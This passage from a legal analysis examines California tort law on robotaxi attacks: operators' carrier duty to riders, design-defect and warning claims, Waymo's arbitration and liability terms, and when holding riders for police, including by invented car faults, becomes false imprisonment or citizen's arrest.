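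The court rejected the transit district's argument that it could not prevent crime on some 2,000 buses without an armed force, and listed measures that would cost little. A driver can warn unruly passengers, remove them from the bus or call the police. The carrier can install radios and alarm lights, and can train drivers on routes with a history of crime. The court added that a carrier need not take all of these steps in every case.

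The court also limited liability to cases where the carrier knew, or should have known, of conditions that made an assault reasonably likely and had the ability to prevent the injury. It was deciding only whether the passengers could pursue their claim, so it did not find that the driver had been negligent.

Part of the court's reasoning applies well to robotaxis. The court said bus passengers are "sealed in a moving steel cocoon" and depend on the driver to summon help or provide a way out. Robotaxi riders can call 911 themselves, but they still depend on the company to get them away from an attack.

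Later cases show that liability depends heavily on whether there was warning of an attack. In the California Court of Appeal's *City and County of San Francisco v. Superior Court (Colbert)* (1994), a man on a city bus took out a pocketknife and stabbed a passenger less than five seconds after the driver saw the knife. The city was not liable, because nothing had put the driver on notice.

The closest case to a robotaxi attack is *D.S. v. The Lion's Limos, Inc.* (2022), a California Court of Appeal decision about a party bus. Strangers approached some passengers who had got off the bus, and one of the strangers pulled out a handgun. The driver yelled for everyone to get back in and began to pull away, but a woman put her arm in the door because her boyfriend was still outside. The driver stopped halfway into the street, and the gunman fired at the bus and killed a passenger.

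The court ruled for the bus company. It found that the driver's duty to act began only when the gun appeared, less than a minute before the shooting, and that the driver then acted with the utmost care. It also noted that none of the cases the parties cited involved an attack on passengers from outside the vehicle. The court did not officially publish the opinion, so California's court rules generally prevent lawyers from citing it as precedent, but it still suggests how judges may reason.

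A robotaxi operator usually gets much more warning than that driver did. Both Fulop and Watson reached Waymo's staff while the attackers were still at the car. In either case, Waymo would have a good defense against liability for the first blow. For harm that came after the riders reported the attack, the dispute would be about what Waymo could still have done.

### Do earlier attacks make the next one foreseeable?

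Earlier attacks alone would probably not make an operator liable for a sudden one. The trial judge in the San Francisco stabbing case relied partly on two earlier assaults on the same bus line. The California Court of Appeal held that those assaults could at most strengthen the case for responding to unruly passengers, and could not create liability for an attack without warning.

Earlier attacks are still important because they affect how well an operator should prepare. Waymo has known since at least 2024 that people block and damage its cars with riders inside. A rider could argue that Waymo should therefore have had trained staff and a clear rule in place before the next call came in.

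California courts often ask whether there were similar incidents "in that location". This test comes from cases about bars and apartment buildings, and it is harder to apply to a fleet. Waymo could argue that one attack on Market Street gives little warning of another in the Marina District. But the man who attacked Fulop's car was angry because it was a robotaxi, and attackers like him target the car wherever it goes. A court that accepted this might count attacks across the city, or across the whole fleet, as similar incidents.

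The more burdensome a precaution is, the more foreseeable the crime generally has to be before a company has a duty to take it. National Law Review's *Lyft Owes No Duty To Its Drivers To Do Background Checks* (2024) describes a case in which a passenger stabbed a Lyft driver. The court found that Lyft had no duty to run background checks on every passenger, because the checks would be "highly burdensome" and the attack was not "highly foreseeable". Lyft did not owe the driver a carrier's duty, but the same reasoning probably applies to riders in a weaker form. A few known attacks may be enough to require an operator to call the police promptly, which takes little effort, but may not be enough to require a new remote driving system.

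### Should the car have driven away?

The rider would argue that a taxi driver could have driven off, and that Waymo knew its cars could not. The rider would say that if a carrier must provide everything necessary for safe travel, it must provide some substitute for a driver's ability to escape.

Waymo reportedly told Fulop that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. But a man punching a side window may not be in the car's path. Driving slowly forward past him carries some risk, because he could hold on or fall under a wheel, but much less than driving into someone standing in front. A rule that keeps the car still in both situations may be too cautious, even if holding still is right when someone is blocking the way ahead.

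Waymo would reply that moving the car can kill someone. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then pulled away and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Kropka, in *“Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits*. Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* explains that the system had failed to detect her underneath, and cites reports of a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. An attacker who slips while climbing on a car could also end up under it. The party bus case also shows that driving away can fail even when a capable human is driving.

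The operator could add that the doors held. This is a good answer in Fulop's case, where nobody got in, but it mostly shows that the riders escaped physical harm. It doesn't establish that keeping the car still was reasonable at the time, when nobody knew whether the windows would hold, and in Watson's case they did not.

A court would also have to decide what the operator had the "ability" to do. The California Supreme Court expects only the care that suits the "character and mode of conveyance adopted". Waymo could say that its mode of conveyance has no driver, so nobody was able to drive Watson away. The rider would reply that Waymo chose that design, and that a company should not be able to reduce its duty by removing the equipment it needs to meet it. The rider has some support from a 1970 case, cited in Advocate Magazine's *Passenger vs. passenger bus assaults*, that requires carriers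 to keep pace with "science and art and modern improvement". The judges had better buses in mind, but the requirement would also fit improvements in remote control.

The operator also owes a duty to people outside the car. It owes pedestrians ordinary care rather than the utmost care it owes passengers, but ordinary care still rules out driving into a bystander to relieve a frightened passenger. The attacker has a weaker claim. California allows reasonable force to protect another person, and a human driver who nudged an attacker aside could rely on that rule. It is unsettled whether a company could rely on it for a decision it had written into software months earlier.

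### What else could the operator do?

The car could creep away at walking pace whenever its sensors detect clear space in some direction. This needs no new equipment and would help when attackers stand to one side, as long as the software can also tell that nobody is under the car or holding on to it. It would do little against people who surround the car or walk along with it.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, suggested to Gazetteer SF that a skilled crisis team could take full control of a robotaxi remotely in an emergency. He was doubtful about giving that power to ordinary call center staff, who would probably take too long to understand the scene. That delay would be a serious problem in a carjacking that lasts 20 seconds, but less so in attacks like Fulop's and Watson's, where a specialist would have had several minutes.

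Waymo's event response team already has a very limited power to move cars, which the company could extend. Doing so would cost money and require a reliable connection and safeguards against hackers. It would also put a human driver back in control, and Waymo would have to answer for that driver's mistakes. Koopman thought the industry was not ready to deal with that question of responsibility.

**Faster help** is the cheapest improvement and the closest to what the court described in 1985. Waymo could make its optional police call mandatory as soon as someone tries to enter or break into an occupied car. It could also give the dispatcher the car's exact location and keep describing what the cameras show until officers arrive.

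Waymo's staff gave police this kind of help in San Mateo. Accounts of the Fulop and Watson attacks do not mention similar help for the riders. A lawyer for either rider would want to know whether staff gave it and, if not, why they paid more attention to suspects than to victims.

Faster help from the operator might not have changed the result for Fulop, because the riders called 911 themselves and police still arrived too late. To win on this ground, a rider has to show that an earlier or better call would probably have brought officers before the injury. This would be easier to show in a longer attack, such as the one on Watson's car.

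### Comparing the risks of staying and moving

A simple calculation helps show when it makes sense for the car to stay still. It follows a 1947 opinion in which the federal judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Here the precaution is moving the car, and the burden is the risk to people outside.

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, 5 riders are seriously injured if the car stays put. Creeping away would prevent 4 of those injuries (80%) but seriously injure 10 people outside. Moving would therefore lead to 11 serious injuries instead of 5, so the car should stay. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

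| Assumption | Injuries if the car stays | Injuries if the car moves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 1 rider + 10 outside = 11 | Stay |
| The path is clear, so moving injures only 1 person outside | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Move |
| Attackers have broken the windshield, so staying injures 50 riders | 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Move |
| The path is clear, but the car also moves in 9 harmless encounters for every real attack | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Stay |

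In general, moving is better when it saves more riders than it injures people outside. With the starting numbers, moving saves 4 riders, so it becomes the better choice once it would injure fewer than 4 people outside.

If half of the 10 people injured outside were attackers and their injuries counted for nothing, moving would still cause 6 counted injuries, compared with 5 if the car stayed. The choice is then close, but the injuries to bystanders are enough to favor staying, even though some readers may feel that an attacker's injuries should count for less.

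The last row of the table matters most for software that cannot reliably recognize an attacker, because even a small risk per move adds up over many false alarms. This is a reason to have a trained person decide instead, as long as that person can recognize attackers more reliably.

In the roughly ten publicly known attacks on occupied Waymos, no rider reported a serious physical injury. With so few cases, the true rate of such injuries could be anything from almost zero to about one in four attacks. Nobody has published figures on what happens when a robotaxi tries to creep away from an attacker.

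The Star reports that, by Waymo's own data, its cars have 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. A 2023 study found that self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a finding Waymo disputed with its own data.

The 90% figure is a good reason to think that riders are safer overall, even allowing for attacks. It is also a reason to be careful about changing the rule, because some of that safety may come from the same caution around people that keeps the car still during an attack. But it would be a weak defense in court. A bus company with an excellent crash record can still be negligent if its driver ignores a fight, and a rider's claim would likewise depend on what the operator did during that attack.

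### Is the car's design defective?

A rider could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the car itself is defective. Unlike a negligence claim, this does not require the rider to prove that the company was careless. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for lawyers who represent injured people, recommends pleading both but warns that product claims are narrower and harder to prove.

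California has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A rider might argue that ordinary users don't expect a taxi to wait while a man smashes its windows, and Waymo might answer that they do expect a robotaxi to stop for people. Under the risk-utility test, the company may have to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. The two sides would argue over the same comparison as in the worked example, using evidence and expert witnesses instead of invented numbers.

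A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn about a known danger. Waymo's terms of service warn that its technology may "function erratically or improperly" and that passengers may not reach their destination, but not that people outside can hold the car in place. Waymo could easily add such a warning, though riders would rarely read it. A rider who sued over the missing warning would have to show that it would have made a difference.

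To bring a product claim, the rider would first have to show that there is a product. A ride is a service, so Cowan advises lawyers to define the product as the driving system, its software and sensors, or their integration into a particular car. The Uber litigation suggests that courts will judge such claims one by one. Judge Breyer dismissed some of the product claims in 2025 but let others about the app's functions proceed, according to Top Class Actions (2025).

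Juries are willing to find driving software defective in crash cases. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* describes a $243 million verdict against Tesla in August 2025 over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving its Autopilot system. The newsletter argues that robotaxi companies should always pay when their cars cause harm. That rule would simplify crash cases, but it is less clear how it would apply to an attack, in which a person outside breaks the window and the car does nothing.

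A rider could also rely on a rule that applies only to carriers. Under the California Civil Code's *Carriage For Reward* (2007), a carrier must provide vehicles "safe and fit for the purposes to which they are put", and no degree of care excuses a failure to do so. A rider could argue that a taxi that strangers can immobilize is unfit for city streets at night. This argument is ambitious, since the same could be said of any vehicle stuck in traffic, but the rider would not have to prove that Waymo was careless.

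Federal law changes little here. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted in May 2026 that Congress had passed no liability statute for self-driving cars. The main bill then pending, the SELF DRIVE Act, would not have protected companies from ordinary injury suits.

### Who can be sued, and what do Waymo's terms allow?

The attacker is the obvious person to sue, but is often unidentified or unable to pay. A rider may also be able to sue the operator and, depending on the claim, its parent company and the car's maker. Cowan points out that the lack of a driver removes a useful option from ordinary ride-hailing cases, where a passenger whose claim against the company has to go to arbitration can sometimes still sue the driver in court.

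The attacker's share of the blame could reduce what the operator pays. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 California law, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays for pain and emotional distress only in proportion to its own fault. Fear is likely to be the main harm in many of these attacks, and a jury would probably put much of the fault on the attacker.

The *Waymo One Terms of Service* (Waymo, 2023) also caps the company's liability at the price of the ride, except for gross negligence or personal injury "to the extent caused by Waymo's negligence or a defect in our Services". A separate clause narrows the personal injury exception by releasing Waymo from claims over the acts of third parties, including negligence claims.

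Read literally, these terms could defeat most claims over an attack from outside. If an arbitrator decided that fear was not a "personal injury", the cap would also limit the claim of a frightened but unhurt rider to the fare. However, the terms apply only as far as the law allows. California courts often refuse to enforce releases for services of public importance, and public transport is likely to count as one. Watson might also argue that his claim is about Waymo's own response, not the acts of the two men.

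The terms also determine where a rider can bring a claim:

- Most disputes go to confidential, individual arbitration, and riders cannot join a class action.
- A rider who starts an arbitration pays up to $250 in filing fees, and Waymo pays the arbitrator.
- Riders can opt out by email within 30 days of first accepting the terms.
- Either side can use small claims court instead.

These terms date from October 2023, but Cowan found an arbitration requirement still in place when he opened an account in March 2026. He considers it enforceable against account holders. It is less clear whether guests are bound, because they have not clicked "I agree". The terms are written to cover them anyway, and Cowan thinks the answer would depend on facts such as whether the guest knew about the terms, had ridden often or was a minor. After an attack on a car with three riders, the account holder might therefore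 have to arbitrate while the two guests could go to court.

Like Waymo, the robotaxi developer Motional asks riders to agree to arbitration, a limit on liability, and an assumption of risk in its *Liability Waiver for Rides*.

### Lawsuits so far

No rider appears to have publicly sued a robotaxi operator over an attack from outside. Riders may have made claims that never became public, because arbitration is confidential and companies often settle privately.

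The most relevant ruling is *Wilkins v. Cruise*, from July 2026. Baller Alert reports that Gino Wilkins sued after being hurt while riding in a Cruise robotaxi. The California Court of Appeal sent the case to arbitration because the app had given enough notice that arbitration was required. The court did not decide what care the company owed. If other courts follow the ruling, arbitrators will decide many of these cases in private, and the law on attacks will develop slowly.

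People outside the car can go to court more easily than riders can. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo and Alphabet in June 2025, according to her lawyers at Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025). She alleges that a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path in San Francisco, and that the system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists failed. Her claims include negligence and strict product liability. As in a claim over an attack, the issue is whether the company should have guarded against something another person did.

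A rider could also sue in small claims court, where an individual can claim up to $12,500. That might cover a course of therapy after an attack. Gazetteer SF reports that Daniel Linley, a tennis instructor, sued Waymo in small claims court after a car allegedly drove off with $1,000 worth of equipment in its trunk.

A rider who wants to sue should act quickly to secure the evidence. Cowan advises lawyers to send Waymo a letter at once asking it to preserve the car's video, sensor data and remote assistance logs. Yahoudai gives the deadline for a personal injury claim as two years, so Fulop would have until January 2028 and Watson until May 2028.

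## When does keeping riders in a stopped car become unlawful detention?

A rider whom staff keep in a stopped car for the police would sue for false imprisonment, whereas a rider under attack who thinks the operator did too little would sue for negligence. Locking the doors is the most obvious way to confine a rider, but lying to the rider can sometimes be enough. The rules on false imprisonment are mostly settled, but no California court appears to have applied them to a robotaxi, so how they apply to robotaxis is mostly inference.

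### What the rider has to prove

California's standard jury instruction on false imprisonment is CACI 1400. Jurors using the verdict form based on it, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1400. False Imprisonment* (2023), decide in turn whether the defendant intentionally deprived the plaintiff of freedom of movement, whether the plaintiff consented, and whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm. The possible means of confinement are physical barriers, force, threats of force, menace, fraud, deceit and "unreasonable duress".

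False imprisonment requires intentional confinement, so a latch that fails by accident does not qualify. The rider might still have a claim about the car's design or the operator's carelessness. The failure could become false imprisonment once staff know that the rider is stuck and choose not to help. The Colorado Judicial Branch's model jury instructions, *False Imprisonment or Arrest*, include a separate instruction on intent to restrict someone "by failure to release".

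The confinement can be short. In *Fermino v. Fedco, Inc.* (1994), a salesperson alleged that her employer had kept her in a windowless room for more than an hour and accused her of stealing. The California Supreme Court used a definition that covers confinement "for an appreciable length of time, however short", and cited a 1950 case to show that 15 minutes can be enough. Fifteen minutes is not a minimum, so a five-minute wait for the police could count too, although a jury would probably award less for it.

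A rider can win a claim for unlawful detention without a physical injury. Emotional distress is often the main harm in these cases, and a rider who suffered no measurable harm can still recover a token sum, such as one dollar. Even that award may entitle the rider to court costs and let them seek punitive damages.

### How a lie can confine someone

The leading California case on deceit is *Scofield v. Critical Air Medicine, Inc.* (Court of Appeal, 1996). A truck accident in Mexico killed a woman and injured her three children. Their father, in California, authorized an air ambulance company, Air Evac, to bring them home. A competitor, Critical Air, knew this but sent its own plane to Tijuana. Its pilot reached the children about 20 minutes before the Air Evac plane and took off with them without telling anyone on the ground which company he worked for.

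The plane took the children to San Diego, where their father had gone to meet them. A jury still awarded the two daughters, aged 11 and 8, $60,000 each for false imprisonment. A psychiatrist testified that the deception had damaged the girls' relationship with authority figures.

Critical Air argued on appeal that false imprisonment requires force or a threat of force, and that the girls had not known they were being confined against their will. The court rejected both arguments. A person can be confined by fraud or deceit, and the girls' agreement to board was not consent because Critical Air had obtained it by misrepresenting its authority. The girls also did not need to know about the wrong while it was happening, since, as the court pointed out, people confined by fraud usually discover it afterwards.

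This second point would help riders who learn only later that staff invented a fault in the car, as well as riders who were drunk. The court relied on the legal scholar William Prosser, who had included intoxicated people among those who might suffer a serious wrong if imprisoned without their knowledge.

But the girls in Scofield were physically confined, because they were on an aircraft in flight. The deceit invalidated their consent to that confinement. A court would have to go further to treat a lie as confinement when the car is standing in a parking lot and the doors work.

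The California Supreme Court came close to that further step in a 1988 case, *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*, which the Scofield court discussed. Tracy Leal, a former member of the Unification Church, admitted that she had been theoretically free to leave, but said the church had held her by making her believe that her family would be damned if she did. The court accepted that a person can be falsely imprisoned through fraud or deceit, but rejected her claim because it depended on the church's religious beliefs. It therefore did not decide how strong a false belief must be to confine someone who could physically walk away.

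### When there is a reasonable way out

A person who can easily leave is not normally confined. Under the Colorado Judicial Branch's instruction, barriers confine someone only if that person knows of no way out that avoids unreasonable risk. This idea is widely accepted, and although the instruction is not California law, jurors there would probably consider the same facts when deciding whether a rider had lost freedom of movement.

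The exit has to be reasonable, so a rider does not have to smash a window, climb out of a moving car or step into fast traffic. A working door may therefore be a reasonable exit at the curb but not in the middle lane of a freeway.

The rider also has to know about the exit. In a robotaxi, a rear door may need two pulls of the handle. Suppose a rider pulls once, thinks the door is locked and asks support to open it. If the agent knows a second pull would open the door but lets the rider go on believing it is locked, the rider has a good argument that the agent used deceit to confine them. An agent who is confused about the handle would lack the necessary intent.

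Someone who stays to avoid trouble or to clear their name has a weaker claim of unlawful detention. Open Casebook's teaching collection *False Imprisonment* includes *Lopez v. Winchell's Donut House*, an Illinois case about an employee suspected of taking money from the register. She went to a back room at her supervisor's request, where two men questioned her without threatening her. She left when she chose to, and the court ruled for the employer. A rider who waits because an agent says "the police would like to talk to you" may likewise be staying by choice, as long as the agent does not suggest that leaving is forbidden.

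### The school bus driven toward a police station

The closest case about a vehicle is the New York Court of Appeals' *Sindle v. New York City Transit Authority* (1973). On June 20, 1967, the last day of term, 14-year-old James Sindle boarded a school bus on Staten Island with 65 to 70 other pupils. Some of them broke lights, windows, ceiling panels and poster frames. There was no evidence that Sindle took part.

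The driver told the pupils off at least once. At one station he let several of them out, went to the back to inspect the damage, and told the rest that he was taking them to the police station. He then closed the doors and drove past several normal stops. Some pupils jumped from a side window when the bus slowed for a turn, and more jumped at the next turn, apparently without injury.

Sindle put his legs, head and shoulders out of a window on the right side, holding the sill. The bus turned right, its rear wheels hit the curb, and he jumped or fell. The wheels ran over the middle of his body.

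Sindle and his father dropped a negligence claim at the start of the trial and relied on false imprisonment. The judge would not let the transit authority plead that the driver had been justified, and excluded all evidence on the point. Sindle won $75,000 for his bodily injuries and $500 for mental anguish. His father won $5,797 for medical expenses and $750 for the loss of his son's services.

The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, ordered a new trial because the transit authority should have had a chance to prove that the restraint was justified. It said that restraining someone is generally lawful if it is done to stop them from injuring others or damaging property in one's care, and is "reasonable under the circumstances and in time and manner".

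A school bus driver has a duty to take reasonable measures to protect both the passengers and the bus. To judge whether this driver had acted reasonably, the new jury would have to consider at least:

- the need to protect the people and property in his charge
- his duty to help investigate the damage and catch those responsible
- how and where the events took place
- whether he had practical alternatives

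The court also said that even someone wrongly confined must take reasonable care when escaping. If the new jury found that Sindle had unreasonably put himself in danger, he could recover nothing for his bodily injuries, even if the driver had falsely imprisoned him. He could presumably still recover for the confinement itself.

The ruling is often useful to an operator, but it did not hold that the driver was justified. The transit authority might well have lost again on the facts the court described. The driver drove off with dozens of pupils because some had broken things, and he kept going after several had jumped out of the window. Stopping the bus and sending for the police would have been safer, although he may have had no radio or telephone on board.

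New York judges still require restraint to be reasonable. New York State courts (2015) cited Sindle when they refused to dismiss a false imprisonment claim over the confinement of the plaintiff's son. They wrote that such confinement is privileged only if it is reasonable, "including its duration and manner".

A California court could find Sindle persuasive but would not have to follow it. Its general test of reasonable time and manner would fit easily with California law, which uses the same test when businesses detain people. Other parts of the decision would be harder to apply. A school bus driver has authority over pupils that a taxi company does not have over adult customers, and the duty to help catch vandals made more sense for a public employee than it would for Waymo. Since 1975, California courts have reduced a careless plaintiff's damages in negligence cases instead of denying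 them altogether, so they might be reluctant to adopt a complete bar in a case of deliberate confinement.

### Protecting property, and the shopkeeper's privilege

A California operator might try to rely on two rules that let businesses detain people. The better known, the shopkeeper's privilege in section 490.5(f) of the Penal Code, almost certainly does not apply to robotaxis. It lets a merchant hold someone for a reasonable time, in a reasonable manner, if the merchant has probable cause to believe the person is taking merchandise from the merchant's premises. A robotaxi rider takes no merchandise, and the car is not a shop.

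The older common-law right is broader. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1409. Common Law Right to Detain for Investigation* (2025) covers any business with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has wrongfully taken or damaged its personal property, or wrongfully obtained its services. A robotaxi operator's cars are personal property, and it sells rides as a service. The instruction doesn't exclude taxi companies, although the cases behind it are about stores. A court would therefore probably let a robotaxi operator use the defense, but this is an inference.

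The operator has to prove the defense. Suppose staff see a rider slash a seat, so they stop the car and hold the rider for ten minutes until an officer arrives. They have reasonable grounds, and ten minutes might be a reasonable time. If they hold the rider for an hour because no officer is free, a detention that began lawfully may become unlawful.

Waymo would also have to explain why it needed to hold the rider. A shopkeeper detains an unknown shoplifter who might otherwise disappear. Waymo has the account holder's name and payment details, and its cameras have recorded the damage, so it could let everyone leave and report the vandalism afterwards. The need to hold someone is greater when the rider is still cutting the seats, or when the damage was done by a guest whom Waymo may not be able to identify.

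The defense does not fit the San Mateo incident well. Nobody has reported damage to the car, and Waymo's staff were concerned about an apparent gun. Waymo might argue that the boys wrongfully obtained a ride because they were under the age limit, but the police say they learned the boys' ages only afterwards. If Waymo's staff didn't know their ages at the time either, age could not have given the staff reasonable grounds to hold the boys.

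Waymo would do better to argue that it was protecting people in the street. California allows reasonable force to protect someone from an attack, so it should also allow a brief, gentle restraint for the same purpose. No court has decided how much danger staff must reasonably believe there is, or whether the rule covers a ruse by a remote agent.

### Citizen's arrest

Section 837 of the California Penal Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*) also allows a private person to arrest someone in three situations: the suspect commits or attempts an offense in the arrester's presence; the suspect has committed a felony, even if the arrester wasn't present; or someone has "in fact" committed a felony and the arrester has reasonable cause to believe it was the suspect.

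**Watching a crime through a camera** probably satisfies the presence requirement for a citizen's arrest. In *People v. Bloom* (2010), a California Court of Appeal case, a man made more than 40 harassing calls to 911 in one evening. A dispatcher sent officers to his location and signed a citizen's arrest form. The court upheld the arrest even though she never left her post. A crime happens in someone's presence if it is apparent to that person's senses, including through an electronic device, and the person making the arrest can leave the physical arrest to the police.

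Bloom also used the telephone to commit the crime, so a court could distinguish that case from one in which a camera only observes a crime. But *In the Officers Omnipresence* (Lanuti, 2021) considers an officer watching a vandal on a live surveillance camera and concludes that the crime would likely count as committed in the officer's presence. For recorded footage, by contrast, Lanuti describes a case in which a federal appeals court declined to find the presence requirement met when an officer had watched part of a videotape of suspected shoplifting.

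The rule refers to a person's senses, so an alert from software would probably not be enough. An employee who opens the live feed after the alert and sees the offense continuing could satisfy the rule, but one who opens it after the rider has put the object away might have only the software's report to rely on.

**A mistake about the crime** is a more serious problem for the operator. In *Cervantez v. J. C. Penney Co.* (1979), the California Supreme Court explained that a private citizen may arrest for a misdemeanor only when the offense "has actually been committed or attempted" in that citizen's presence. A police officer needs only probable cause. But *Citizens Arrest*, a legal guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, cites several appeals court decisions for the view that probable cause is enough for a citizen too.

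The difference matters when the gun is a toy. If an operator must show that the rider actually committed the offense, a reasonable belief that the gun was real would not justify an arrest for shooting it. The operator could instead justify the arrest by another offense that did happen, such as underage drinking. For felonies, the wording of Section 837 also requires that someone actually committed one, although the Alameda County District Attorney's Office again treats probable cause as the only requirement.

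**Lying to riders about why the car has stopped is hard to reconcile with the procedure for a citizen's arrest.** The guide advises a citizen to tell the suspect that they are under arrest, or have an officer do so. Staff who tell riders that the car has broken down are hiding the arrest from them. The operator might argue that the arrest began only when officers told the riders they were under arrest, but it would then need another justification for keeping them in the car until that point.

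An operator can also make an arrest without meaning to. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1403. False Arrest Without Warrant by Private Citizen* (2025), calling an officer, reporting the offense and pointing out the suspect can count as a citizen's arrest. Waymo's staff did something close to this in San Mateo. Once a plaintiff proves an arrest without a warrant, the defendant has to justify it.

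An operator that calls the event an arrest could also lose its property defense. The Supreme Court held in Cervantez that a merchant's probable cause defense covers a detention but not an arrest. The operator's lawyers would therefore have to describe the event carefully, and the company's call to the police might contradict their description.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1408. Affirmative Defense* quotes decisions that let police officers detain someone when specific facts suggest the person may be involved in crime. A company has no such general power to hold people while it investigates a suspicion. If the police direct the stop, constitutional limits may also apply.

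### Can riders consent through the terms of service?

An operator could add a term in which riders agree to stay in the car if staff suspect a crime. Consent defeats a false imprisonment claim, so the term would help the operator, but probably less than it hoped.

Consent has to cover what actually happens to the rider. Riders accept that the doors stay closed while the car is moving and that staff can end a trip, but that doesn't mean they agree to stay in the car once the trip is over. In criminal cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1242. Misdemeanor False Imprisonment* requires consent to be free, voluntary and given with knowledge of the nature of the act. A jury in a civil case might also doubt that a rider who scrolled past a clause months earlier knowingly agreed to wait for armed police.

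Even a clear clause would have limits. A guest may never have accepted the terms. A rider who asks to get out has withdrawn any agreement to stay, and a court would be unlikely to let a taxi company enforce that agreement with a locked door. Under Scofield, consent obtained by fraud is not real consent, so the clause may not protect the company if staff use a false story. These are inferences from general rules, since no court has publicly interpreted such a clause for robotaxis.

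### Four ways to keep a rider in place

The table applies the rules to an adult rider whom staff want to hold for the police.

| Situation | Is the rider confined? | Operator's best defense | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the doors from opening | Yes | Protecting people or property | Confinement is settled; the defense depends on the facts |
| Staff disable the car but the doors work | Usually not | The rider could leave | Fairly settled at a safe curb, less so in traffic |
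| Staff invent a fault so that the rider waits | Possibly | The rider could leave, or seemed dangerous | Deceit can confine someone, but nobody has tested this kind of lie |
| The car drives to a police station | Yes, if the rider cannot stop it | Citizen's arrest | Mostly inference |

A rider has the simplest case when the car's doors will not open. A physical barrier is one of the listed means of confinement, and a stranger looking at the car would see that the rider could not leave. The operator would have to show that both holding the rider and the length of the hold were reasonable. An apparent shooting would be a strong reason to hold someone, while a spilled beer would be a very weak one. Even after an apparent shooting, keeping the doors locked would be hard to justify if a fire started or the rider became ill.

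The operator also needs a reason to hold each person inside. If one passenger damages the car while a companion sits quietly, staff may have grounds to hold only the first. A locked car holds both, so the companion would have the better claim for unlawful detention. The same problem arose on the bus in Sindle.

**Disabling the car** usually just ends the ride. A taxi driver may refuse to go farther, and a passenger who can get out at the curb still has freedom of movement. This is Waymo's strongest argument in San Mateo, if the police are right that the doors worked.

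Where the car stops can affect whether keeping a rider inside is unlawful detention. A rider in a disabled car on a freeway, or on a bridge with no walkway, may have no reasonable way out. The operator would be confining that rider if it chose the place because the rider couldn't reasonably leave. A rider who can leave only by abandoning a suitcase in a locked trunk might also argue that the operator used unreasonable duress, although the argument would be much weaker if staff offered to open the trunk.

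**A false story about a fault** is the hardest situation to judge. The rider can point out that the jury form lists deceit, and that the story was meant to keep people in the car. The police spokesperson in San Mateo openly described that purpose. Waymo would find it difficult to argue that any confinement was accidental.

The operator would reply that the story did not confine anyone. A friend who falsely says "I'm five minutes away" keeps someone standing on a corner, but nobody would call that imprisonment. A lie seems much more like confinement when it makes a person believe that leaving is impossible, dangerous or forbidden. "The doors are jammed" would qualify, and so might "there is live current around the car". "The car is having trouble" is closer to the friend's excuse, because it gives riders a reason to wait without telling them they must.

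The riders' claim would therefore be much stronger if staff added "please stay inside for your safety", and stronger still if a rider asked to get out and staff replied with another lie. The riders would also have to show that they stayed because of the story, so those who would have stayed anyway have a weak claim. In Scofield, the evidence was that the older girl would not have boarded if someone had told her the truth.

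Saying nothing about the police is safer for the operator than lying, but not completely safe. In Scofield, the court described the evidence as concealment or nondisclosure, since the crew had let the girls assume that the crew's plane was the right one. Ending a trip without mentioning the police is less misleading, because the riders can see that the ride is over and decide for themselves what to do.

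If a court found that the false story confined the riders, Waymo could still argue that an apparent gun justified the ruse. Telling armed people that the police are coming could provoke them to run or shoot, and a short ruse is gentler than locking them in. That would be a good argument for the few minutes it took officers to arrive, but a much weaker one for a ruse used on someone who was only drinking.

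Deceit also increases the criminal penalty for false imprisonment. Under section 237 of the Penal Code, which the court quoted in Scofield, false imprisonment by fraud or deceit can lead to a state prison sentence. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge staff who believed they were stopping a shooting, but the heavier penalty is a reason for customer support not to use ruses routinely.

A car that drives to a police station confines the riders if they cannot stop it, because nobody can safely leave a moving car. A working "Pull over" button would give them a way out. If staff disabled the button or ignored a rider who pressed it, that would show they meant to hold the riders.

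The property defense would be hard to apply to driving riders to the police, since a trip across town goes beyond the reasonable detention to investigate that it allows. Citizen's arrest fits better. A private person who makes an arrest must deliver the suspect to an officer, so driving to the police could be a lawful way to complete a valid arrest. But officers can come to the car, and under Bloom the arrester may leave the task to them. So an operator would struggle to justify driving the suspect anywhere unless waiting at the roadside was dangerous.

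Riders might call the trip a kidnapping. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1215. Kidnapping* (2025) requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant used force or fear to move someone a substantial distance without consent. A false story alone would not meet that test. It is less clear whether keeping someone in a moving car by remote control counts as force. Even if it does, a valid citizen's arrest is a defense, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1226. Defense to Kidnapping* (2006).

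### Why advice to stay inside during an attack is different

During an attack from outside, staff may also want riders to remain in a stopped car. Waymo did not falsely imprison Fulop when it told him that he would be OK with the doors locked, because the advice did not confine him. He knew about the man outside and could open the door, and the company was giving an opinion about which choice was safer. Bad advice could still support a negligence claim.

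The attackers, rather than the operator, may be committing false imprisonment. If two men stand in front of a car and refuse to let it leave, they are using a physical barrier, and a woman inside who would have to walk past them has no reasonable way out. Police and prosecutors have generally treated attacks on Waymos as vandalism, but a rider could argue that the attackers also confined her. The operator's software stops the car for the men, but the operator does not share their intent.

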